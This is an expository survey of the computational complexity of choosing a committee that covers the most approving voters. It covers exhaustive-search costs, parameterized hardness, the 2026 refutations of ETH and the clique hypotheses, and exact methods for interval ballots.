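### Published uses of exhaustive search

Researchers who simulate elections often keep them small enough for exhaustive search. Faliszewski, Slinko and Talmon (2018), in *The Complexity of Multiwinner Voting Rules with Variable Number of Winners*, studied a rule that does not fix the number of seats. It ignores blank ballots and elects the smallest committee in which every voter approves at least one member, so computing it amounts to solving set cover. The three researchers generated 10,000 elections with 20 candidates, in which each voter approved each candidate independently with probability one half, and found the winners by trying every committee. The smallest committee had 2.63 members on average with 20 voters and 4.08 with 100 voters.

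A rough calculation explains these small numbers. A pair of candidates misses a given voter with probability 1/4, so it covers all 20 voters with probability (3/4)^20, or about 0.3 per cent. There are 190 pairs, so an election has on average 0.6 pairs that cover everyone. A trio covers everyone with probability (7/8)^20, or about 7 per cent, and there are 1,140 trios, so almost every election has at least one that does. With 100 voters, an election has on average between seven and eight committees of four that cover everyone, and almost no election has a trio that does.

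The search took little computing time. Twenty candidates have about a million subsets, so 10,000 elections involve about ten billion committees. With 20 voters, checking them takes about ten seconds at a billion committees a second. Faliszewski and colleagues explain that they chose small elections because the results are fast to compute even for NP-hard rules. They also call their model of the voters the most basic scenario. Real voters don't approve candidates at random, so the average sizes are a poor guide to how many seats a real electorate would need. But an exhaustive search takes the same time for any ballots, because it tries every committee.

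Exhaustive search also works for goals unrelated to coverage. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) used it to find the committee that violates the fewest of a list of fairness conditions. Their elections had 50 voters and five, six or seven candidates, with every possible number of seats. Combined with 17 ways of generating ballots, this gave 255 settings, and they generated 25,000 elections for each. No election had more than 35 possible committees, but across all the elections they had to score about 93 million. They used the results to train neural networks that act as voting rules, and generated a second, equally large set of elections to test them.

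Real elections can be just as small. Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Practice*, analysed 1,070 Scottish council contests, most of which had six to nine candidates for three or four seats. In the second ward of Midlothian in 2012, 5,132 voters chose three councillors from seven candidates, which allows 35 possible committees. Bardal and colleagues counted how many met various conditions of proportionality. All 35 met a condition that reserves seats for any large enough group of voters who rank the same candidates on top. Twelve met another, which forbids a committee if at least a third of the voters all prefer the same losing candidate to every member. An algorithm that returns only the best committee cannot produce such counts. The study also used integer programming, to find how close the best possible committee comes to an ideal of proportionality.

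Scottish wards have between 661 and 14,207 voters, with a median of 4,863, according to *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026). Scottish voters rank candidates, so computing coverage would require assuming that voters approve every candidate they rank. With 14,207 voters, trying every committee of four from nine candidates would take about 28,000 operations, or about 30 millionths of a second.

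Simulations in research articles vary more in size. The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) lists the sizes that many of them used. A 2018 study of approval rules by Lackner and Skowron simulated elections with 24 voters, electing four of eight candidates or three of six, so there were at most 70 possible committees. Another 2018 study, of heuristics (fast methods that may not find the best committee), used 100 candidates and 100 voters, with 1,000 elections for each data point on the Chamberlin–Courant rule. If there were ten seats, an exhaustive search would take almost ten hours per election, which is manageable for a single election. Each data point would take more than a year, which is a good reason to look for another method.

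### Judging an election in advance

The running time in seconds on one core is roughly C(m,k) × n/64, divided by a billion. A thousand seconds is about a quarter of an hour, and 100,000 seconds is a little over a day. Beyond about 100 million seconds, even 32 cores would need more than a month.

The next table uses the same estimate to give the largest number of candidates for which one core can finish within an hour when there are 10,000 voters.

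| Seats | Most candidates |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 5,170 |
| 5 | 309 |
| 7 | 105 |
| 10 | 53 |
| 20 | 37 |

With up to seven seats, most real ballot papers are well within the limit. With ten or more seats, the limit depends mainly on the number of candidates, and adding seats beyond 20 makes little difference. Once the number of seats passes half the number of candidates, the search becomes easier again. For 20 seats, the stored unions roughly double the time, so a search estimated at an hour may take two.

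If there are at most 30 candidates, the comparison should include the table's running time, m × 2^m. The table is better when there are many voters and about half of the candidates win, while the rows are better when there are few seats. With 30 candidates, five seats and 10,000 voters, the rows need about 22 million operations and the table needs at least 16 billion.

When the numbers are too large for a calculator, the bounds are enough to tell whether trying every committee is feasible. For a parliament with 300 seats and 2,000 candidates, the lower bound (m/k)^k is about 10^247, so no computer could try every committee. If the upper bound gives a short running time, the search is feasible.

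If trying every committee would take too long, other exact methods may still be feasible. Fischer, Künnemann and Redzic (2026), in *Conditionally Tight Algorithms for Maximum k-Coverage and Partial k-Dominating Set*, use the running time of exhaustive search, about m^k, as the baseline for faster algorithms to beat. Integer-programming solvers can also find the best committee without trying them all. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), which uses maximum coverage to pick varied sets of personas, describes its integer program as highly tractable in practice.

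## Whether exhaustive search can be beaten when k is small

Exhaustive search takes polynomial time for any fixed number of seats k, but each extra seat raises the power of m by one. A better method would keep the same power for every k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time at most f(k) times a fixed power of the input size, where f can be any computable function.

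Vertex cover is a problem where a search can beat exhaustive search when k is small. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes the method. To decide whether k vertices can touch every edge of a graph, the algorithm repeatedly picks an edge that none of the vertices chosen so far touches. Any cover must contain one of the edge's two ends, so the algorithm tries both. Each choice uses up one of the k vertices, so there are at most 2^k sequences of choices. For k = 10 that is 1,024, however large the graph is, while exhaustive search on a graph with 1,000 vertices would have about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten vertices to check.

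Neither property guarantees a fast program. If f(k) is 2^(2^k), filling six seats takes more than 10^19 steps. The exponent in exhaustive search's running time grows with k, yet the search elects five members from 100 candidates in 12 seconds when there are 10,000 voters.

### Why the power probably has to grow with k

Evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable comes from translating another problem into it, as in an NP-hardness proof. But here the new problem's k may depend only on the old problem's k, not on the size of the input. The translation from 3-SAT to vertex cover breaks this condition because a larger 3-SAT instance gives a larger k, so vertex cover can be both NP-hard and fixed-parameter tractable.

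The usual starting point is the Clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph has k vertices that are all neighbours of one another. On a graph with V vertices, trying every group of k vertices takes about V^k steps. W[1] is the class of problems that translate into Clique under the stricter condition. The conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] is that no algorithm solves Clique in F(k) times a fixed power of V steps. Molter compares the conjecture's role to that of P ≠ NP.

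Clique turns into a committee election with the same k. Make k slates, each with one candidate for every vertex of the graph, and let k seats be open. Then add two groups of voters:

- For each slate, a slate voter approves all of its candidates.
- For every two slates, take each choice of a vertex u for one and v for the other such that no edge joins u and v, including u = v. A pair voter approves everyone on the first slate except u and everyone on the second except v.

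A committee of k that covers all the slate voters must contain exactly one candidate from each slate. It then misses a pair voter only if it contains both u from her first slate and v from her second. So some committee covers everyone exactly when the graph has k vertices that are all neighbours of one another. Finding five such vertices in a graph of 100 becomes the problem of filling five seats from 500 candidates. If maximum coverage were fixed-parameter tractable, Clique would be too.

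The class W[2] contains all of W[1]. *Beyond 2-approximation for k-Center in Graphs* (Jin, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2025) notes that the k-dominating set problem is W[2]-complete. This means that it belongs to W[2] and that every problem in W[2] translates into it, just as every problem in W[1] translates into Clique. Dominating set is a special case of maximum coverage with the same k, so maximum coverage is W[2]-hard, and a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would put every problem in W[2] in FPT. The assumption W[2] ≠ FPT is safer than W[1] ≠ FPT, because W[1] ≠ FPT implies it.

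If W[2] ≠ FPT, no algorithm for maximum coverage takes 2^k × (mn)³ steps, or 2^(2^k) × (mn)^100 steps. But the assumption doesn't rule out methods faster than exhaustive search, such as one that takes m^√k steps, which would be m³ for nine seats instead of m⁹. It also puts no limit on how fast the problem can be solved for any single value of k, such as five.

### Why m^k looked like the limit

Until October 2026, researchers had much sharper evidence and a method that matched it. Eisenbrand and Grandoni's 2004 method solves dominating set, in which there are as many voters as candidates. With m of each, checking one committee at a time takes about m^k × m steps, because there are about m^k committees and each is checked against m voters. Their method removes the extra factor of m by checking many committees in one calculation.

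We can split a committee into two halves of k/2 members and make a table with a row for every possible half and a column for every voter. An entry is 1 if the half leaves the voter uncovered and 0 otherwise. To count the voters that two halves together leave out, we count the columns where both rows have a 1. In the election with ten voters and two seats, each half is a single candidate. A leaves out voters 1, 2, 9 and 10, and B leaves out voters 6 to 10, so together they leave out 9 and 10 and cover the other eight. Multiplying the table, as a matrix, by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped) gives the number of voters left out by every pair of halves at once.

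The gain comes from methods that multiply matrices faster than the schoolbook rule. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power for which some method multiplies two N × N tables in about N^ω operations. The schoolbook rule takes about N^3 operations, so ω is at most 3, and Strassen showed in 1969 that it is below 2.81. For tables with far more rows than columns, the number of operations is close to the number of entries in the answer, all of which any method has to write down. The table of halves has about m^(k/2) rows and only m columns, so the whole calculation takes about m^k steps for eight seats or more. Fischer and colleagues point out that the method also finds the k vertices that together dominate the most vertices, which is the graph version of maximum coverage.

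This improvement matters more in theory than in practice. Bit rows already pack 10,000 voters into 157 machine words, and for ten seats and 100 candidates the product table would have about 75 million rows and as many columns, far too many to fit in an ordinary computer's memory.

Pătrașcu and Williams showed in 2010 why nobody had reduced the power below k. Their argument assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns puzzles like 3-SAT in which each rule names q settings instead of three. SETH is the conjecture that for every δ > 0 there is some q for which no algorithm solves these puzzles with N switches in 2^((1 − δ)N) steps. If SETH is true, trying all 2^N positions of the switches is nearly the best method once the rules are long enough.

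The translation divides the N switches into k groups of equal size and creates a candidate for every way to set the switches in one group. Each rule becomes a voter who approves every candidate whose settings satisfy the rule. Each group also gets one extra voter, who approves only that group's candidates. A committee of k that covers every voter must therefore contain exactly one candidate from each group, so its members together set every switch and satisfy every rule. Conversely, any solution of the puzzle gives such a committee.

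A puzzle with 100 switches and 400 rules becomes an election with five seats, 405 voters and about 5.2 million candidates, because each of the five groups of 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings. The translation through vertex cover needed 900 seats for a puzzle of this size. This translation keeps the committee small, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of switches.

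Suppose an algorithm could elect five members in m^4.9 steps. The election has about 2^(N/5) candidates, so the algorithm would solve the puzzle in about 2^(0.98N) steps, whatever the length of the rules, which would contradict SETH. For dominating set, the argument excludes every exponent below k, for any fixed k of at least three. The weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) already excludes running times such as F(k) × m^√k.

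Researchers still held these beliefs firmly in 2025, when Jin and colleagues wrote about the k-center problem. In that problem, one chooses k vertices so that the greatest distance from any vertex to the nearest chosen one is as small as possible. Deciding whether that distance can be 1 is the dominating set problem. They wrote that, under "widely believed hypotheses", it seemed impossible to guarantee a distance less than twice the smallest possible in fewer than about V^k steps.

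### The January 2026 bounds

The m^k limit applies to the worst case over all ballots. Elections can be easier when no candidate has many supporters or no voter approves many candidates. Let s be the number of supporters of the most popular candidate, and let f be the number of names on the longest ballot. In January 2026 Fischer and colleagues worked out how much small values of s and f reduce the running time.

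One tool is a simple exchange argument that reduces the number of candidates to search. If each candidate has at most s supporters and each voter approves at most f candidates, then some best committee lies entirely within the (k − 1) × s × f + 1 candidates with the most approvals. Suppose a best committee has a member X outside this list. The other k − 1 members have at most (k − 1) × s supporters, who together approve at most (k − 1) × s × f candidates. The list therefore contains a candidate Y who shares no supporter with those members. Y has at least as many approvals as X, so replacing X with Y cannot reduce the coverage, and any other member outside the list can be replaced in the same way.

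Suppose a prize has 10,000 entries and five winners, no entry has more than 20 supporters, and nobody votes for more than three entries. The argument leaves 241 entries, which reduces the number of possible committees from about 8 × 10^17 to 6.5 billion. At most 4,820 voters support at least one of the remaining entries, so an exhaustive search takes about eight minutes on one core.

For two seats, short ballots allow an even faster calculation. The program first adds the two candidates' approvals for every pair, then goes through the ballots and subtracts 1 from a pair's total each time both names appear together. For A and B this gives 6 + 5 − 3 = 8. A ballot with three names requires only three subtractions. The correction is more complicated with three or more seats, because a voter who approves three members adds three to the sum of approvals and the pairs subtract three. The program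 must therefore also look at triples to count her.

Fischer and colleagues' algorithm for larger k divides the committee into three blocks. If no voter approves members from all three blocks, the coverage can be computed from pairs of blocks. The best committee then corresponds to the heaviest triangle in a larger graph whose vertices are the possible blocks, and fast matrix multiplication helps to find that triangle. The main technical step is proving that the algorithm can either reduce the election to this search or identify some members of a best committee with little computation.

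The resulting running time is

min{ (f × min{n^(1/3), √s})^k + min{m, f × min{√n, s}}^(ωk/3), m^k },

multiplied by a function of k and by a power of s × f that does not grow with k, plus the time to read the ballots. The final m^k is exhaustive search. The rest of the formula improves on it in the exponent if n is well below (m/f)³ or s is well below (m/f)², where "well below" means smaller by some fixed power. When n is about √m and f is about m^(1/3), for instance, the running time is about m^(k/2), the square root of what exhaustive search takes.

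Suppose an election has 1,000 candidates and 10,000 voters, with at most 400 supporters for each candidate and at most ten names on each ballot. Using the value of ω explained below, the two terms are about 200^k and 178^k, compared with 1,000^k for exhaustive search. For five seats, the formula is about 2,000 times smaller than 1,000⁵. But the theorem allows an extra factor of some power of s × f. Here s × f is 4,000, so even its first power would eliminate the gain. For 20 seats, the gain is a factor of about 10^14, but the calculation would still take about 10^46 steps. The theorem settles how the exponent depends on the ballots, but it would not help anyone count votes in either case.

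In the graph version, Fischer and colleagues express the running time with t, the largest number of vertices that any k vertices dominate:

min{ t^(3k/2) + min{t², m}^(ωk/3), m^k }.

In January, ω was known only to lie between 2 and about 2.372, which left two cases. When t² is at most m, the second term is t^(2ωk/3), which is larger than the first term if ω is above 9/4 and smaller if it is below. At ω = 9/4, both terms equal t^(3k/2).

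The matrix multiplication exponent ω is exactly 9/4. According to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), decades of refinements had lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.371177 when OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4. OpenAI published that bound on October 6. Its proof did not explicitly construct the algorithms, but that paper supplies a construction. On November 24, OpenAI published a proof that ω is also at least 9/4, as Aaronson reported the next day.

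The January formula for graphs therefore simplifies to a running time of min{t^(3k/2), m^k}. Its two terms are equal when t² is at most m, and when t² is larger the second term is m^(3k/4), which is smaller than t^(3k/2). The algorithm improves on exhaustive search whenever t is well below m^(2/3). In a network of a million people where nobody has more than about 1,000 friends, the exponent of m falls from k to roughly 3k/4. The general formula for elections does not simplify this way, because s and f can differ.

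Fischer and colleagues also proved matching lower bounds under two assumptions. The k-Clique Hypothesis is that no algorithm can find k mutual neighbours among V vertices in much less than V^(ωk/3) steps. The triangle method takes this long: it treats each possible group of k/3 vertices as a single vertex of a larger graph and looks for a triangle there. The 3-uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis replaces edges, which join two vertices, with hyperedges, which join three. A hyperclique is a set of vertices in which every three form a hyperedge, and the hypothesis is that finding one with k vertices takes about V^k steps, as exhaustive search does. Fischer and colleagues noted that at ω = 9/4 both assumptions would lead to the same lower bound for graphs in which the largest number of neighbours is about √m, but the assumptions did not survive the year.

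### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT on October 16, 2026, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's model found one independently, and OpenAI published first, on October 26. Both algorithms count a puzzle's solutions as well as deciding whether one exists. Both companies had their results verified in Lean, though according to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's Lean proof has a slightly weaker bound than its paper.

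For rules of any fixed length, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(O(N log log N/√log N))

steps, times a power of the number of switches and rules. ETH was the conjecture that the exponent must be at least cN for some constant c above 0. In the new exponent, N is multiplied by log log N/√log N, which shrinks towards 0 as N grows, so for large N the exponent falls below cN for every c. This refutes ETH. It also refutes SETH, which implied ETH.

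The multiplier shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant hidden in the O set to 1, it is 0.97 for a million switches and still 0.46 for 10^100 switches. The true constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules. The version in the paper's main text does so below 2^(10^10) switches. No computer could store a puzzle large enough for the algorithm to use the new ideas.

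There is also no simple way to turn these algorithms into a faster method for elections. Seven switches can identify one of 128 candidates, so 35 can identify a committee of five. But whether a given voter is covered can depend on all 35, so each voter's condition is far too long for a rule of three settings. Breaking it into short rules requires extra switches for each voter, and with 10,000 voters the puzzle would have well over 10,000 switches. Molter describes a similar obstacle in writing clique problems as puzzles.

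Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simplified versions of the proof within days, and that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary refutation in November. Simpler proofs may help somebody find a practical algorithm, but none exists yet.

The refutation does change what we know about the m^k limit. Pătrașcu and Williams proved that if someone can elect five members in m^4.9 steps, then someone can solve the puzzles in 2^(0.98N) steps. While solving the puzzles that fast seemed impossible, this was strong evidence against a fast election method. The implication still holds, but we now know that the puzzles can be solved that fast, so it no longer supports the lower bound. Nobody has shown that the bound is false. Computational Complexity makes the same point about ETH and SETH in general.

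### The clique hypotheses fall too

The January lower bounds depended on two assumptions other than ETH, so the refutation of ETH alone did not affect them. Both assumptions failed within a few weeks.

Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir refuted the k-Clique Hypothesis in November 2026, in *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*. According to *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space* (Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof, 2026), Vassilevska Williams and Zamir's algorithm counts the groups of k mutual neighbours in V^((ω/3 − c)k) steps for every sufficiently large fixed k, where c is a positive constant that depends on neither k nor ω. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) confirms that this contradicts the hypothesis, which allowed no saving proportional to k in the exponent.

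The gain over exhaustive search can be modest. The method of Jabal Ameli and colleagues counts groups of six mutual neighbours in V^5.97 steps, compared with V⁶ for exhaustive search. For 10,000 vertices, that is about a quarter fewer steps, before counting the extra work in each step. The triangle method takes only V^4.5 steps but needs enormous tables, while the new method needs almost no memory. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the main construction.

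Three groups refuted the Hyperclique Hypothesis at about the same time. Fischer (2026), who had helped to prove the January bounds, describes the refutation in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* as almost entirely due to AI, saying that it came out of a long chat with ChatGPT and that Claude refined it. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, gave a faster algorithm for the case of four vertices and hyperedges of three, which is the version of the hypothesis that the January bounds assumed. The third refutation, *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026), explains that refuting ETH had not been enough to settle whether the Hyperclique Hypothesis was true.

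The new methods exploit a gap in older proofs that seemed to rule them out. To count hypercliques of four vertices x, y, z and w, an algorithm can use four tables, one for each three of the vertices. It must add up the products of the four matching entries over all V⁴ choices. It can combine the tables in pairs, in either of two useful orders. Austrin, Kaski and Kubjas had proved that any method that sticks to one order takes about V⁴ steps. Fischer's algorithm splits the sum into parts and picks the cheaper order for each part. The splitting relies on an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out:

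u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ + (u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂).

The identity replaces two products with three, but the swapped products can be grouped differently from the originals. After the algorithm has applied the identity repeatedly, every part takes little computation in at least one of the two orders. Fischer notes that Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT follows a closely related strategy.

Fischer's running time for hyperedges of three vertices is V^3.99999. He did not try to improve the constants, and for a million vertices the saving is about one part in 7,000, which the overhead would certainly outweigh. The result still refutes the hypothesis that no saving in the exponent is possible.

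The algorithms known in January work as well as before, but the proofs that nobody could improve on them no longer support that conclusion. Fischer writes that such lower bounds "have now lost their basis". If no voter approves more than three candidates, a committee's coverage is the sum of its members' approvals, minus the overlaps of pairs, plus the overlaps of triples. The numbers for single candidates and pairs can be divided among the triples that contain them, which gives every triple a fixed weight. A committee's coverage is then the total weight of its triples, so the best committee is the heaviest hyperclique. Fischer shows that the new method finds the heaviest hyperclique of k vertices faster than exhaustive search, by a fixed power of the number of vertices, whenever k is more than twice the size of the hyperedges. Here the hyperedges are triples, so the result applies to elections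 with seven or more seats.

The January theorem had implied that exhaustive search was optimal for some of these elections, namely those with at least about (m/3)³ voters and a candidate with at least about (m/3)² supporters. With 300 candidates, that would be a million voters and 10,000 supporters. The lower bound is now known to be false in that range, although the improvement over exhaustive search is too small to notice in practice. Whether exhaustive search can be beaten is open again for longer ballots, which dominating set requires.

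### Lower bounds that still have support

The W[2]-hardness result still stands, because none of the new algorithms put Clique or dominating set in FPT. If FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm for maximum coverage has a running time in which the exponent of the input size stays fixed as k grows. Proofs that this exponent must grow in proportion to k used to rely on ETH and now need another assumption.

Szeider has proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis. It concerns graphs whose vertices are arranged in a grid with k rows and k columns, where the task is to find k mutual neighbours with one in each row. Trying all k^k choices takes 2^(O(k log k)) steps. The hypothesis is that no algorithm needs only 2^(o(k log k)) steps, where the exponent becomes negligible next to k log k as k grows. Szeider proved that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm solves Clique in time F(k) × V^(o(k)). Because the election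 with k slates has k seats and k × V candidates, the hypothesis would also exclude F(k) × m^(o(k)) for maximum coverage. That would rule out m^√k but not m^(k/2).

This hypothesis is weakly supported because it used to follow from ETH, and after ETH was refuted, Szeider made it an assumption to keep the bounds that depended on it. Molter reports some progress against it, since OpenAI's technique would give a faster method for grids in which very few pairs of rows contain two vertices that are not neighbours. Nobody knows how to extend this to all grids. Many related conjectures were refuted within a few weeks, so a month or two without a refutation is not much evidence for this one.

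Stearns and Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis in 1990, nine years before ETH. Under it, no algorithm solves puzzles of length L, with rules of any length, in 2^(L^(1 − ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above 0. OpenAI's algorithm is consistent with this, because N log log N/√log N eventually exceeds N^0.99. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that most lower bounds based on ETH survive under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent. For vertex cover, ETH excluded 2^(o(V)) steps, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis still excludes 2^(V^0.99). The same holds for elections with large committees, because vertex cover can be translated into an election in which each edge becomes a voter.

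For small committees the Satisfiability Hypothesis is less informative, but it still rules out some methods when k grows slowly. Dividing the N switches of a 3-SAT puzzle into √N groups and applying Pătrașcu and Williams's translation gives an election with √N seats and about 2^√N candidates. A method that took m^(k^0.9) steps for every k would then solve the puzzle in about 2^(N^0.95) steps, which the hypothesis excludes. This argument gives no bound for a fixed number of seats, such as five.

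Some lower bounds need no unproved assumption, but they cover fewer algorithms. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) studies circuits with a fixed number of layers of logic gates. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* explains that, for hypercliques, such circuits need nearly as many gates as exhaustive search has cases, in several ranges of sizes. The fast algorithms of November are not circuits of this type, so the two results do not conflict, and the lower bound does not settle how fast an ordinary computer can run an election.

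The full limit of m^k can still be derived from an assumption weaker than SETH. Cygan and colleagues proposed that no algorithm solves puzzles with rules of unlimited length in 2^((1 − ε)N) steps times a power of the number of rules. Brunner and colleagues point out that this remains open, because the new algorithms require rules of a fixed length. Pătrașcu and Williams's translation works for rules of any length, since a longer rule becomes a voter who approves more candidates. If Cygan and colleagues are right, no algorithm elects k members in m^(k − ε) steps times a fixed power of the number of voters, for any fixed k of at least two. This is compatible with the faster methods for voters who approve only three candidates, because the translation produces elections with very long ballots, often with more than half of all the candidates on them.

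## Ballots that make the exact answer easy

The hardness proofs use specially constructed elections with many voters, many different ballots, and overlaps that follow no simple pattern. An election that lacks one of these features can be easy to solve exactly, even with thousands of candidates and dozens of seats.

### Few voters, or few different ballots

If there are few voters, we can keep a table with one entry for every set of voters. The entry f(S) is the smallest number of candidates whose supporters, taken together, are exactly the voters in S. At first f is 0 for the empty set and infinite for every other set. The program then takes the candidates one at a time. For a candidate whose supporters form the set Z, it goes through every set S and checks whether adding the candidate to the committee for S gives a smaller committee for the union of S and Z:

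f(S ∪ Z) = the smaller of f(S ∪ Z) and f(S) + 1.

After the program processes the last candidate, the greatest coverage is the size of the largest set S for which f(S) is at most k. If the committee that covers S has fewer than k members, any other candidates can fill the empty seats. To recover the committee's members, the program stores with each entry the candidate who last improved it and the set from which that improvement came.

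This method is a dynamic program, meaning it builds its answer from a table of answers to smaller problems. With n voters and m candidates, it takes m × 2^n steps, whatever the number of seats. For 20 voters and 1,000 candidates, that is about a billion steps, or a few seconds. The fast zeta transform avoids the factor m, but the dynamic program is simpler and gives the committee as well as its coverage.

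Voters with identical ballots are covered together, so the program can treat them as one voter with a larger weight. In the election with ten voters and two seats, voters 3, 4 and 5 have the same ballot, and so do voters 7 and 8. That leaves seven different ballots, so the table has 128 entries instead of 1,024. If 5,000 members of a society each copy one of 15 recommended lists, the table has only 32,768 entries.

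Ranked ballots need a different method because it matters which committee member represents each voter. Betzler and colleagues go through every way of dividing the n voters into k groups, one for each seat. For each division, they use a standard matching algorithm to find the best way to assign a candidate to each group. There are at most k^n divisions, which is about 9.8 million for ten voters and five seats.

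Lackner and Skowron observe that it is natural to rely on the number of voters when small groups hold elections. A jury or a company board is small enough. A public election rarely qualifies, because a dozen candidates allow 4,096 different ballots, and the table is already too large for any computer at about 50 different ballots.

### Candidates on a line

Suppose we can arrange the candidates in a line, perhaps from left to right in politics, so that every voter approves an unbroken stretch of it. *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences* (Elkind and Lackner, 2015) studies such ballots. With them, we can find the best committee exactly even when there are many voters and seats, because if we add members from left to right, the number of voters each one newly covers depends only on the member added just before.

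Number the candidates from left to right. Let F(i,j) be the greatest coverage of a committee of j whose rightmost member is candidate i, and let new(p,i) be the number of voters who approve i but not p. Then F(i,1) is the number of i's supporters, and for j of at least two

F(i,j) = the maximum, over all p to the left of i, of F(p,j − 1) + new(p,i).

Here p is the next member to the left of i. If a voter approves i and some member to the left of p, her stretch includes p, so she approves p too. So i adds exactly the voters who approve i but not p, and the program doesn't need to track members further left. Betzler and colleagues published this recurrence in a form that minimises misrepresentation.

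For example, let 20 voters fill three seats from six candidates.

| Candidates approved | Voters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 5 and 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 |

The values of new(p,i) come straight from these ballots:

| | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 | i = 5 | i = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| p = 2 | | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
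| p = 3 | | | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| p = 4 | | | | 4 | 6 |
| p = 5 | | | | | 2 |

The recurrence then fills the table of F from left to right, one column for each seat:

| Rightmost member | One seat | Two seats | Three seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | | |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 | 19 |

The last entry is 19, the largest of 8 + 6, 12 + 6, 13 + 6 and 14 + 2. The sum 13 + 6 has candidate 4 as the next member to the left, and the 13 came from candidate 2. The committee is therefore 2, 4 and 6, which covers every voter except the one who approves only candidate 1. Candidate 3 has the most supporters and belongs to both of the best pairs, but is not on the committee.

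Filling the table takes about k × m²/2 steps. With 100 candidates and ten seats, that is about 50,000 steps, while exhaustive search would try 17 trillion committees. To find new(p,i), the program tallies the ballots by their first and last names and keeps running totals, which takes about m² further steps. Sornat and colleagues reduced the time for interval ballots to little more than one step per voter by treating the ballots as a graph in which two voters are neighbours if their stretches overlap.

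Nobody has to know the order in advance, because an algorithm Booth and Lueker published in 1976 finds a suitable order, or shows that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the table of ballots.

For rankings, the corresponding condition is single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has a favourite position on the line and likes candidates less and less as they get further away in either direction. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948, and a vote on a tax rate is a typical case. Elkind and Ismaili note in *OWA-Based Extensions of the Chamberlin–Courant Rule* that this is equivalent to a voter's top two, top three and so on all forming unbroken stretches of the line. A voter with single-peaked preferences who approves her top few candidates therefore casts an interval ballot. The recurrence also works for the rankings themselves if new(p,i) becomes the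 total misrepresentation that i removes. Monroe's scheme, which gives all members groups of equal size, becomes easy less reliably. Betzler and colleagues solve it in polynomial time for approval ballots on a line, but prove that it stays NP-hard for some other measures of misrepresentation.

Ordering the voters works as well as ordering the candidates, provided each candidate's supporters are consecutive, as they might be if voters are ordered by age. We first drop every candidate whose supporters all support some other candidate too, keeping one of any set of candidates with identical supporters. This never lowers the greatest coverage, because the other candidate covers all the same voters. Lassota and Sornat (2026), in *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules*, prove a more general version of this for all Thiele rules, which can also count a voter's second and third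 representatives. If we order the remaining candidates by their first supporter, their last supporters fall in the same order. Every voter then approves consecutive candidates, and the recurrence applies. Dropping these candidates also shortens an exhaustive search for any ballots.

For other Thiele rules, the dropped candidates can matter, and the case of voters on a line remained unsolved for more than ten years. *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences* (Manurangsi and Sornat, 2026) solved it with Google's AI model Gemini, which produced the main theorem and the idea for the algorithm.

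### Total unimodularity

*Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* (Peters, 2016) gives a method that does not require finding the line. It writes the election as an integer program. Each candidate has a variable that is 1 if the candidate has a seat and 0 otherwise, and each voter has a variable that is 1 if she counts as covered and 0 otherwise. The program maximises the sum of the voters' variables, subject to the conditions that the candidates' variables add up to k and that no voter's variable exceeds the sum of the variables of the candidates she approves.

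If we let every variable take any value from 0 to 1, the integer program becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. But its best solution may assign fractions of seats. For example, the graph of two separate triangles gives an election with six candidates, six voters and three seats. If each candidate gets half a seat, every voter has a total of one, so all six count as covered in the linear program, while a real committee covers at most five.

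The halves come from dividing by a determinant. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the region its conditions allow. Each corner solves a system with as many equations as variables. By Cramer's rule, each variable's value there is a whole number divided by the determinant of a square block of coefficients. In a triangle, the rows of the block are 110, 011 and 101, and its determinant is 2.

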